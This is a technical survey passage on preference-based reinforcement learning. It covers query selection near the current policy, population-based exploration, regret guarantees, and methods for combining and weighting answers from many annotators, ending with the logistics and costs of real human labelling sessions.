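*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason seemingly informative queries can be wasted. PEBBLE and similar systems choose pairs from stored experience, much of which comes from earlier versions of the policy. If the Pong agent has stopped hiding in a corner, a label on two clips of corner play may make the reward model more accurate overall but does little to improve the agent's next game. Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment.

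The first demonstration used an agent that had to move across a flat surface to a goal. The agent got only eight labels, each on a pair of five-step segments. Choosing pairs at random or by disagreement picked many segments from places that the current policy no longer visited. Choosing from the latest behaviour led to much better learning.

A simple bound explains why accuracy near the current policy is useful. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step, averaged over what the policy does, and the value network adds a fitting error of at most $\alpha$. Then

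$$\text{average error in value}\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

As with outdated rewards in a replay buffer, small errors at every step add up. The bound excludes errors about behaviour that the policy never produces, but it only concerns how well the agent evaluates its current policy. To improve, the agent also needs to estimate the reward for behaviour it doesn't produce yet.

Their method, QPA, modifies PEBBLE in three ways. First, on most tasks it chooses pairs at random from the last ten episodes, whereas PEBBLE's queries in these experiments came from the last 100. Second, half of the experience the agent trains on also comes from those recent episodes. Third, QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of every labelled pair and gives each the original label. QPA uses a single reward model, so it needs no ensemble to choose its queries.

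The scores below are averages over five runs with a simulated annotator that made no mistakes. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also generates labels for pairs its reward model is confident about.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
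| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference methods on all nine tasks and at every label budget. Some of the margins are unconvincing, though. In drawer opening, its success rate was 65% and PEBBLE's was 58%, but both had standard deviations of over 40 percentage points.

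Part of QPA's benefit comes from drawing queries from recent episodes. On the first three tasks in the table, Hu and colleagues changed only where PEBBLE's queries came from, and performance improved considerably. The chosen segments also became much more likely under the current policy. But a very small pool doesn't always help, because recent episodes can be too similar to compare usefully. The researchers also didn't test disagreement within the recent pool, so uncertainty may still help in choosing among recent pairs.

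Misalignment also can't explain every earlier case in which selecting queries by disagreement gave little or no benefit. Hu and colleagues cite the Atari result of Ibarz and colleagues as one such case, but the clips in that experiment already came from the latest round of training. The 2017 system also took its segments from recent play. The queries matched the policy reasonably well in both cases, so a poor estimate of uncertainty is a more likely cause.

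### Behaviour that nobody has seen yet

A selection rule can only choose from behaviour the agent has already produced. If the Pong agent has never won a point, neither entropy nor information gain can select a clip of a won point, however many candidates the system examines.

Searching old experience more widely doesn't solve this. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer, performance fell. The older segments mostly showed behavior the agent had abandoned, and only occasionally something better. QPA still depended on the agent's own exploration, and it performed worse when the researchers removed the learning algorithm's built-in reward for acting unpredictably.

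RUNE, one of the methods that Nabail and colleagues compared with UBP2, directs this exploration towards uncertain rewards. It gives the agent the average predicted reward plus a bonus that grows with the predictors' disagreement. An untried shot can therefore score higher than a familiar one with a higher predicted reward, as with UBP2's plans. Once the agent plays the untried shot, annotators may soon see it.

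Hu and colleagues cite RUNE as evidence that exploration can reduce the number of labels an agent needs. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) are more sceptical. They argue in *PB2* that the reward is often most uncertain for behaviour unrelated to what the agent can currently achieve, and that networks in an ensemble quickly become too similar for their disagreement to mean much. The UBP2 experiments support this scepticism, since removing the bonus for reward uncertainty hardly changed that system's success rate.

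### A population of agents

PB2 trains several agents at once, normally three, and compares clips from different agents. All of them share one reward model. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. Each of the others maximises

$$\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\log q(i\mid s)$$

where $q(i\mid s)$ is the probability, according to a separate network, that situation $s$ came from agent $i$. The second term rewards an agent for going where the others don't. If the network can only guess among three agents, $q$ is 1/3 and the logarithm is −1.10. If it identifies the agent with 90% confidence, the logarithm is −0.11. With $\lambda=0.5$, being recognisable is therefore worth about 0.5 per step.

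An agent gets this bonus only while its total learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's. If the anchor earns 100, an agent that earns 85 has to drop the bonus and concentrate on the learned reward until it reaches 90. The aim is to show annotators behaviour that is different but still fairly good. (The threshold needs positive totals. If the anchor earned −100, another agent would need −90, which is better than the anchor.)

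After each round of labels, PB2 copies the anchor's networks to the other agents and suspends the bonus for a while, so these agents can adapt to the new reward before spreading out again.

Driss and colleagues tested PB2 with very few simulated labels on two navigation tasks. The last column shows a population without the bonus, in which each agent maximises the reward from a different ensemble member. Higher scores are better.

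| Task | Labels | PB2 | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | No bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 | −321 |
| 2D navigation | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 | −168 |
| 2D navigation | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 | −214 |
| 2D navigation | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 | −116 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 30 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 | 73 |
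| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 | 118 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 | 107 |

PB2 had the best average in six of the eight comparisons, but it came last in the maze with eight labels. Each average comes from five runs that varied widely, and PB2 even scored worse on the 2D task with eight labels than with six. Its lead in the maze with 20 labels is more convincing than its narrow lead over PEBBLE with 12 labels. RUNE usually did worse than PEBBLE, so its bonus did not help much here.

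In one run on the 2D task, QPA and PB2 learned similar rewards from the same four labels, and both rewards favoured the wrong part of the map. After 20 labels, QPA was still stuck there, while one of PB2's agents had found the way to the goal. The bound for QPA doesn't rule out this failure, because labels on current behaviour can make a reward accurate around a mediocre policy without revealing a better one.

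Varied behaviour may also make clips easier to judge. In tests on simulated walking robots, a simulated annotator answered at random whenever the two clips' true rewards differed by less than 10% of the larger one, as with clips worth 40 and 37. Under this rule, PB2 scored about 750 on the two-legged walking task, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. When the annotator made no such mistakes, PB2 and QPA performed about equally well. These results, from ten runs per method, suggest that a population helps most when annotators struggle to tell similar clips apart, although no people took part.

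The population without the bonus performed much like QPA on the walking tasks, so training more agents on different ensemble members did not help on its own. This supports the claim that these ensembles produce little variety. Training extra agents also takes more computation. Three or four agents worked best, because larger populations have to share the same small number of labels.

### What theory can guarantee

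None of these experiments shows that an agent will go on to find the best policy. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for an agent that gathers its own behaviour and asks about it. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent runs two policies, $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$, and an annotator compares one trajectory from each. The measure of performance is regret, which here means the total amount by which these policies fall short of the best one:

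$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(V^*-V^{\pi_t})+(V^*-V^{\pi'_t})}{2}$$

$V^*$ is the average total reward of the best policy, and $V^{\pi}$ that of policy $\pi$. If the best policy is worth 10 and the agent tries two policies worth 7 and 9, the round adds 2 to the regret. (Knox and colleagues use the same word for the shortfall of a single segment.)

The guarantee needs three assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as speed or distance to a goal. Answers must follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to whole trajectories. The agent must also have a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any choice of weights.

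The method fits the reward weights to the labels so far, then draws random weights around the fitted ones, with more variation in directions that the labels constrain less. The agent trains a policy for the randomly drawn reward, and the annotator compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. If the labels leave the value of edge shots in Pong unclear, some draws will assign them a high reward, and the agent will try them. Random sampling replaces an explicit search for the policy with the largest exploration bonus, which is computationally intractable in general.

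With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is then at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\kappa\,d^3\,T\,\log^3(dT/\delta)}$$

Total regret keeps growing, but the average per round shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Ignoring the logarithm, running four times as many rounds halves the average regret, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by about 2.8.

The factor $\kappa$ is the one from Zhan and colleagues' offline bound, now computed from the largest possible difference in total reward. The regret bound includes only the square root of $\kappa$, but even that multiplies the bound by about 148 if the difference is 10. The bound has no coverage coefficient, because the agent doesn't rely on somebody else having recorded the right behaviour.

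Low regret also means that the agent performs reasonably well while it learns. A second version of the method is for cases where only the final policy matters. It explores without trying to perform well, so the policies it uses during training may be poor, but the shortfall of its final policy shrinks at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

### Asking in batches

Waiting for an answer after every round would be impractical with people, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also analyse a version that asks in batches. For every pair, the system records the difference $x$ between the feature totals of the two trajectories. It adds up these differences in a matrix

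$$V=\lambda I+\sum xx^{\top}$$

whose determinant grows as the pairs cover more directions. The agent collects pairs until asking about all of them would raise the determinant by a set factor, $1+C$. The system then selects queries one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most. It stops when the determinant is as large as it would be if annotators had answered every pair once.

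Suppose there are two features and four candidate pairs, with differences of (2, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). If $V$ starts as the identity matrix, asking about all four gives a determinant of 11. Asking only about (2, 0) gives 5. Asking about it again would give 9, but (0, 1) gives 10, so the system chooses (0, 1) next. A second question about (2, 0) then raises the determinant to 18 and ends the selection. The annotators answer three queries instead of four and never see the two pairs with the small difference of (0.5, 0).

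This rule follows D-optimal design, a statistical method for planning experiments to estimate several unknown quantities as precisely as possible. Unlike information gain, the rule doesn't use the current reward model's predictions.

Several annotators can answer a batch at the same time. With $C=1$, the regret bound grows only by a factor of about 1.4, and the number of batches increases with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With ten features, running ten times as many rounds adds about 33 batches to the limit. Batching lets the agent wait less often, but the agent doesn't necessarily need fewer answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ requires a number of queries proportional to $T$.

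In experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated preferences and ten runs, all versions came close to an agent trained on the true reward. The version with selected batches performed best and used significantly fewer queries. This is an easy task, however, and the theory is hard to apply to image-based games such as Pong, where agents learn from pixels with no list of reward features. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for every reward that a neural network can represent. Each round also requires another run of reinforcement learning.

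The random draws also depend on a sound measure of uncertainty, which the matrix $V$ provides in a linear model. In the PB2 experiments, the population without a bonus used the same idea with a neural ensemble and gained little. The proof also assumes that all the answers reflect a single reward, so it doesn't cover a crowd whose members want different things.

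## How are the answers of many people turned into one reward?

Even people who share one goal give conflicting answers, because they make mistakes, and some make many more than others. The simplest remedy is a majority vote, in which several annotators judge the same pair of clips and the reward model trains on the answer most of them gave.

A majority vote works well when the annotators are about equally reliable. If three people each err independently on 20% of queries, the majority is wrong on only 10.4%. A vote works badly for the earlier crowd of three, whose members err on 10%, 40% and 40% of queries, because the majority is wrong on 20.8%. The other two correctly outvote the best annotator on 3.6% of queries but wrongly outvote her on 14.4%. Adding four more annotators who err 40% of the time would lower the majority's error rate only to 20.7%.

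A better vote gives more weight to better annotators. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, give the best weights for annotators who err independently. For someone who errs at a rate $e$ whichever clip is better, the weight is proportional to

$$\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The best annotator gets a weight of 2.20 and the other two get 0.41 each. Their combined weight is only 0.81, so her answer always wins and the error rate returns to 10%. The other two still help show when her answer is less reliable, since the chance that she is right falls from 90% to 80% when both disagree with her. With six such annotators instead of two, the combined weight is 2.43, so they can overrule her if they all agree. This lowers the error rate slightly, to 9.9%.

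### Reliability without the right answers

These weights depend on the annotators' error rates, which are unknown because the true preferences are what the system is meant to learn. But accurate annotators agree with others more often than careless ones do. In the crowd of three, the best annotator agrees with each of the two weak ones on 58% of queries, while the weak ones agree with each other on 52%.

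Parisi and colleagues turn such differences into weights with a method called the spectral meta-learner (SML):

1. Record each answer as 1 for the first clip or −1 for the second.
2. For every two annotators, compute the covariance of their answers, which is positive if they tend to agree and zero if their answers are unrelated.
3. Arrange the covariances in a matrix and compute its leading eigenvector, the single set of weights that best accounts for the whole pattern of agreement.
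4. For each query, multiply every annotator's answer by her weight, add up the results, and take the sign of the total as the crowd's label.

Suppose the system shuffles the clips, so that the first is better half the time. If errors are independent, the covariance between annotators $i$ and $j$ is then

$$(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

This is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ for the best annotator and either of the others, and $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ for the two weak ones. Every entry is a product of two personal numbers, so the matrix is

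$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.16&0.16\\0.16&0.04&0.04\\0.16&0.04&0.04\end{pmatrix}$$

and its leading eigenvector is proportional to (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The best annotator gets four times the weight of each of the others and outvotes them. (The ideal ratio is 5.4. The SML uses an approximation that is most accurate for people who do little better than guessing.)

Each annotator agrees perfectly with herself, so the measured values on the diagonal are all 1 and contain no information about reliability. Parisi and colleagues replace them with values estimated from the rest of the matrix. If the 1s stayed in this small example, the weights would be in the ratio 1 to 0.77 to 0.77, and the two weak annotators would again outvote the strong one.

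A crowd that is mostly wrong can also show the same agreement as one that is mostly right, because flipping the sign of every weight fits the covariances equally well. Parisi and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that most annotators do better than chance.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to justify. Suppose the two weak annotators always copy each other. Their covariance rises to 1, and solving the same equations now gives an estimated error rate of 0% for them and 42% for the best annotator. People who have never met can also make the same errors, for example when the camera angle hides the robot's foot, and this has a similar effect on the estimates.

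The estimates also need enough queries. With 100 queries, a measured covariance is typically off by about 0.1, which is more than the covariance of 0.04 between the two weak annotators. A larger crowd helps because the method can combine the agreement of more pairs, and 15 people form 105 pairs.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed an older approach that estimates the labels and the annotators' error rates together. In its usual form, which Li and Yu (2014) describe in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, the method starts from the majority vote, estimates how often each annotator departs from those labels, uses these rates to recompute the probability of each label, and repeats the last two steps until the values settle.

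In the crowd of three, the estimated error rates after the first round are 18% for the best annotator and 24% for each of the other two. The weak annotators look better than they are because their own answers helped decide the vote. At those rates, they would still outvote the best annotator. But the labels remain probabilities, so the estimates can continue to improve. With unlimited queries, five more rounds bring the estimates to 23% for the best annotator and 36% for the others, which is enough for her answer to outweigh theirs combined. Further rounds move the estimates closer to the true values.

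This procedure can get stuck in a local optimum, depending on where it starts. Parisi and colleagues found that the SML's labels were a better starting point than the majority vote.

The full Dawid-Skene model gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each possible correct answer. With two possible answers, the matrix has two free numbers, so it can describe someone who favours whichever clip is on the left. If ties count as a third answer, the matrix has six. Li and Yu warn that the full model often overfits small datasets, and also consider a version with one accuracy per person.

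The model is practical for crowds because annotators can skip queries. But *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that the model is sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people err, while majority voting is robust to them. If the annotators are similar or their errors are strongly related, a plain vote may be safer.

### Crowd-PrefRL

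Chhan and colleagues use the SML in the online loop. In each labelling session, their system picks pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and every annotator labels every pair. The SML then combines the answers into one label per pair, and the rest of the loop works as usual.

All the annotators were simulated. Each followed the Bradley-Terry formula with a randomly chosen steadiness, flipped up to 20% of answers at random, and could give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Most error rates fell between 15% and 40%. All the annotators erred more often on pairs of nearly equal value, so they didn't quite satisfy the independence assumption. The results therefore also indicate that the SML tolerates some violation of it.

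The first test compared the label errors of the SML and the majority vote for 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15), on a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk. The SML made fewer errors in about 90% of crowds. Most differences were between 0 and 4 percentage points, and they were larger in crowds whose error rates varied more. The SML also did better than the best individual annotator in nearly all crowds.

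To test whether this improved the agent, Chhan and colleagues trained agents on labels from two crowds of 15. They chose the first crowd because the SML's labels were about 4 points more accurate than the vote's, and the second because the two were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, agents trained on SML labels got higher returns (total true rewards) on all three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and running. On the two walking tasks, their returns were close to those of agents trained on perfect labels. With the second crowd, the advantage was much smaller.

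Chhan and colleagues believe that small improvements in the labels compound, because a better early reward improves later training. The pattern across the two crowds fits this explanation. But the first crowd came from near the top of the usual range, so its results overstate what an average crowd would gain.

The reported returns also leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs, to limit the effect of outliers. This doesn't obviously favour either method, but it makes the results look more consistent. If ten runs scored 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, the standard error of their average would be 96. For the middle six it would be 76, even though averaging fewer runs usually gives a larger standard error. An engineer who can do only one run also needs to know how bad the worst ones were.

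### A minority that disappears as the agent improves

The SML can also reveal that some annotators have different preferences from the rest. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people comparing clips of a Hopper. Eleven preferred clips in which it moved forward faster, and four preferred clips in which it jumped higher.

The researchers trained the agent in this test on the average of the two true rewards, not on the crowd's feedback. They took 100 recordings after 25,000 steps and another 100 after 100,000. The simulated crowd judged 100 pairs from each set.

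The SML weights separated the two groups at 25,000 steps, with a boundary near zero, but no longer did at 100,000 steps. Early on, recordings with more forward movement tended to have slightly less height, so the groups often chose different winners. Later, recordings that were better on one measure were usually better on the other, so the groups rarely disagreed.

The same happened with a crowd of 150, of whom 40 wanted height. A standard clustering method found two groups from the early weights and one from the later weights. When the researchers applied the SML to the two early groups separately, the labels were wrong on about 1% of queries for the minority and on none for the majority. Training a separate reward for each group would therefore be feasible, but the researchers did not do it.

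The evidence supports the claim that both groups would rank the later agent's recordings in the same order, which is weaker than Chhan and colleagues' conclusion that the agent satisfies both groups. If one recording scores 10 for speed and 5 for height, and another scores 20 for speed and 10 for height, everybody prefers the second. But an agent trained only to jump might reach a height of 30, and the minority would prefer that to either recording if they could see it.

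In online training, disagreement therefore depends on the current policy as well as on the people. If a system uses only the latest answers to find groups in the crowd, it could miss a division, and then give a poor reward when the policy moves to behaviour that divides the crowd again. Keeping the early answers, with a record of who gave them, would guard against this.

The SML multiplies each answer by the annotator's weight, so a negative weight reverses the annotator's votes. This is useful against a saboteur, but it can also hurt a minority with a legitimate goal. If someone who likes high jumps has a negative weight, her vote for a clip counts as a vote against it, which is worse for her than being ignored.

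### Trainers who judge single actions

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) also estimates trainers' reliability online, but from a different kind of feedback. Trainers say whether a single action was right or wrong, and the agent also receives the ordinary reward from its environment.

If a trainer gives the right verdict with probability $C$, and has called an action right $\Delta$ more times than wrong, the method multiplies the action's probability by a factor proportional to

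$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}$$

Two approvals from a trainer with $C=0.8$ contribute a factor of 16, while two from a trainer with $C=0.3$ contribute a factor of 0.18, which makes the action less likely. The ideal voting weight is again the logarithm of $C/(1-C)$. After new feedback, the method alternates between estimating the best actions and estimating each trainer's $C$, much as the Dawid-Skene procedure does with labels. It uses the agent's own policy as its starting guess of the best actions.

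In a small version of Pac-Man, agents that assumed $C=0.8$ did poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that estimated $C$ did well at every value. An agent that assumed 0.8 when that was the true value performed best, so estimating $C$ lowers performance somewhat when reliability is already known.

After an episode, the agent chooses which actions to ask about, picking those whose optimality is most uncertain given the earlier feedback and its own experience. The researchers tested this with four simulated trainers, whose values of $C$ were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent had to keep blood glucose in a healthy range.

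| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random queries | Uncertain actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The figures are the share of time in range, averaged over all of training and five runs. Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. In grid-world games, choosing uncertain actions helped most when the agent had to pass through a narrow gap, and made almost no difference when many routes led to the goal.

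These tests don't compare the estimated weights with a plain vote among the four trainers, so it's unclear how much the weighting contributed. The method also stores a separate value for every situation and action, which is impossible for a game like Pong, where the agent sees images.

### Trust, ignore or reverse

A method that needs everyone's answer to every query uses up annotators quickly. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate reliability when each query goes to only one person. Their online method, TriTrust-PBRL, adds a number $\alpha_k$ for each annotator $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

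$$P_k(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If A's reward is 1.0 higher than B's, an annotator with $\alpha_k=1$ should pick A 73% of the time. One with $\alpha_k=0$ is guessing, and one with $\alpha_k=-1$ picks A only 27% of the time. The system learns each annotator's $\alpha_k$ together with the reward. When the current reward favours A, an annotator's $\alpha_k$ rises if she picks A and falls if she picks B. If she is guessing, her answers move $\alpha_k$ in both directions, so it tends to stay near zero.

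Annotators don't need to see any of the same pairs, because all their answers train the same reward model. If three people's answers fit one reward and a fourth person's answers to entirely different queries keep contradicting it, the fourth person's number becomes negative. Her answers can then still help train the reward model, with her preferences reversed.

Reversing the reward and every $\alpha_k$ together changes none of the predictions. The system could therefore learn a reward for exactly the wrong behaviour and treat the reliable annotators as deliberately answering wrongly. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with zero reward for everything and equal trust in every annotator, so the majority determines the direction of the first update.

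In tests without an agent, a starting reward of zero led to the correct direction in all 200 runs when three annotators were reliable and one reversed every preference. A large random starting reward did so in only 36% of runs. With one reliable annotator and three who reversed every preference, starting at zero led to the wrong direction in every run, so the method depends on a reliable majority as much as voting does.

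Hosseini and colleagues then added TriTrust to PEBBLE and tested it with four simulated annotators, three reliable and one consistently wrong. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero, and RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust's success rate. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME was not designed for annotators who are consistently wrong. When the fourth annotator guessed at random instead, all the methods learned the task and the gaps between them were smaller.

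They also tried a version of the Dawid-Skene model in the same loop, giving each annotator a probability of reporting the preference that the reward implies. On a walking task with two reliable annotators, two who guessed and one who gave contrary answers, this version's return levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to about 700, while TriTrust's stayed at about 950.

A contrary annotator can be more useful than one who guesses, because contrary answers can be reversed. With two reliable annotators, two who guessed and one contrary one, the walking agent scored 533 after 500 answers, compared with 263 when the fifth annotator guessed too. The contrary annotator led to a higher score in three of the four such comparisons. But the contrary annotators in these experiments preferred exactly the opposite of the true reward. Someone who enjoys long rallies in Pong doesn't want the agent to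 lose, so reversing her answers would mislead the reward model about what everyone wants.

A single number per person also can't describe someone who is an expert on driving but knows little about walking robots. Hosseini and colleagues don't model expertise that varies with the situation, and leave it for future work. In an earlier online study that they mention, Daniels-Koch and Freedman did include it, but specified each annotator's expertise in advance.

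An agent can also use answers collected before it starts learning online. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) does this with preferences from raters of varying competence, in a simple setting where each decision is a single choice. Modelling the raters' competence significantly reduced the reward the agent lost while learning.

### How to spend 1,500 answers

In a session with 15 annotators, Chhan and colleagues use 1,500 answers to label 100 pairs, because every annotator labels every pair. With the same 100 queries per person, the annotators could instead label 1,500 different pairs once each. A full run of 1,000 pairs takes 15,000 answers, and the task with the four-legged robot takes twice as many.

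Suppose all the annotators are equally reliable, and before anyone answers, each clip in a pair is equally likely to be the better one. Information theory then gives the most that the labels can reveal:

| Error rate per person | Error rate of a 15-person vote | 100 pairs, 15 answers each | 1,500 pairs, one answer each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | below 0.01% | 100 bits | 797 bits |
| 25% | 1.7% | 87 bits | 283 bits |
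| 40% | 21.3% | 25 bits | 44 bits |

A hundred pairs can give at most 100 bits of information, however many people judge them. After the first few reliable answers about a pair, further answers mostly confirm what those already showed. New pairs also cover more of the agent's behaviour, which matters when the policy keeps changing.

However, the table overstates the advantage of new pairs. Its figures are calculated as if every pair were unrelated to the others, but 1,500 pairs from one version of a policy will include many similar clips. The figures also depend on the reward model averaging out the mistakes, even when 25% of the single labels are wrong, but Tien and colleagues found that just a few wrong answers can lead to much worse policies.

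Asking several people the same query is more useful when the purpose is to learn about the annotators. Without shared queries, a system can compare annotators only through the reward model, which is poor early in training. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the reward and the trust values can be recovered, apart from the direction and scale, if annotators share enough queries. The proof doesn't cover their own experiments, in which annotators shared no queries. Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Chhan and colleagues compare repeating queries with asking new ones when the total number of answers is fixed.

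A study can also combine shared pairs with new ones. If all 15 people judge the same 20 pairs, that takes 300 answers and leaves 1,200 for new pairs. Twenty shared pairs are too few to estimate error rates precisely, but they might expose someone who answers at random or consistently disagrees with the others. The SML as Chhan and colleagues use it requires an answer from every person on every pair, so it could process only the shared pairs, while the Dawid-Skene model allows missing answers.

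Taking a majority vote on repeated answers also discards how close the vote was. If the true reward difference is 0.41, each person picks the better clip 60% of the time, but the majority of 15 people picks it 79% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority votes would learn a difference of 1.31, more than three times the true value. Using the share of votes as the label, such as 9/15 for the first clip, avoids this exaggeration, but only if people disagree because they are uncertain about a goal they all share.

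### When the crowd is divided

In the Hopper crowd, 11 of 15 people would choose a clip of fast running over one of high jumping. If the reward model trains on all their answers together, it learns a reward difference of $\ln(11/4)$, or about 1.0. It would learn the same difference from 15 people who all wanted speed but erred 27% of the time. A single averaged reward describes that second crowd well, but it implies a mild preference that nobody in the Hopper crowd has.

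Averaging people's answers can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose 15 people compare three clips of Pong: a quickly won point, a long rally that ends level, and a medium rally that ends in a lost point. Eight people care about points and rank the clips in that order. The other seven prefer longer rallies, so they rank the long rally first, the medium one second and the quickly won point last.

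If everyone judges every pair and the reward model trains on all the answers, the best fit gives the long rally a reward of 1.52, the quick winner 0.91 and the medium rally 0. The agent would learn to prolong rallies, although eight of the 15 people would rather see it win the point. When every pair has the same number of answers, this fit ranks the clips by how many comparisons each one wins, as the Borda count does in elections. The long rally wins 22, the quick winner 16 and the medium rally 7.

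A majority vote on each pair would put the quick winner first, by eight votes to seven, and the other seven people's preferences would have no effect on the ranking. The average would also put the quick winner first if nobody ever saw the medium rally. In online learning, the agent's policy determines which clips people can compare, so a divided crowd's averaged reward can rank clips in a different order even if nobody changes their mind.

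*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) addresses this by learning a distribution of rewards across people instead of a single value. For the quick winner, the distribution could show that some people rate it highly and others poorly, whereas an average would show only that it is fairly good. Chhan and colleagues object that this approach may need a lot of data and restrictive assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and that it has been limited to offline learning. It also doesn't settle what the agent should do when people disagree. The agent could maximise the average, avoid behaviour that anyone strongly dislikes, or follow a different policy for each group.

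Another approach is to combine several reward models. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four on fixed crowd labels, so the method is offline. A separate network sets the weight of each model's reward based on the clip. The models are meant to specialise in different standards, such as a steady gait or fast progress, which a single model would have to average.

On six walking and running datasets labelled by 100 people, policies trained with this mixture scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same design with a single reward model. The difference was much smaller on five robot-arm tasks, where the success rate was 74.6% with the mixture and 73.4% with the single model. Four models can fit more complicated patterns than one, whoever gave the labels, which could also explain the advantage. But when the researchers used labels from only ten people, with the same number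 of pairs, the advantage on the walking and running tasks almost vanished. This suggests that the mixture captures some of the variety in a larger crowd.

However, PrefMoE's weights depend on the clip, not on who is watching it. If one person likes a long rally and another finds it tedious, the system gives that rally a single reward. To give it a different reward for each person, the system would also need a record of who gave each answer.

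## What does it take to keep real people in the loop?

In the online experiments so far, most of the crowds were simulated by programs, which answer immediately, at any hour and for free. Real people need instructions, pay or goodwill, and a reason to be at a screen while the agent trains.

### A labelling session in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* includes the instructions given to its contractors. They signed up for a slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page at roughly that time, and compared pairs of clips, with each clip lasting one to two seconds. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up arrow for "tie", and the down arrow for "can't tell". They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average.

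Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because a short clip often makes little sense to someone who has never played. Their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip, regardless of whether one player had more lives or had reached a later level. A player who had died before the clip began counted as average. If contractors had given credit for earlier events, the reward model would have assigned that credit to whatever was on the screen during the clip.

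Some of the guides for the simulated robots were close to reward functions written in words. Contractors judging Hopper were told to prioritise movement to the right and use height to break ties. For an arm reaching towards a target, they were told to prefer staying at an intermediate distance over being near for part of the clip and far away for the rest. A reward proportional to distance would rank an arm that stays at distance 5 equal to one that spends half the clip at 0 and half at 10, but the guide asked people to penalise large distances more heavily. The contractors' preferences were therefore partly the researchers' own, much as in the crowd that Yuan and colleagues trained with expert examples.

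People can't judge what a clip doesn't show. The benchmark's rewards penalise large torques in the robots' joints, but viewers can't see torque, so the researchers removed that penalty.

The length of the clips was a compromise. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, while for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per clip but less useful per frame, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which the time needed was roughly proportional to length.

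At this speed, 5,000 labels take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, by the paper's estimate. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics card and cost about $25. These 2017 prices exclude the researchers' time and any time contractors spent waiting. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total, so, according to the paper, reducing labels further had diminishing returns.

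Repeating all seven Atari games three times with human labels would have taken people over 100 hours. A program can label the same runs without human labour, which helps explain why the human results are single runs.

### Nine hours of work in ten days

Ibarz and colleagues put human labelling speed at 750 answers per hour, so their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours. Training covers 1.2 million steps every six hours, with one labelling session in each interval, so a run of 50 million steps lasts more than ten days. Annotators work for less than 4% of that time, but someone has to be available every six hours.

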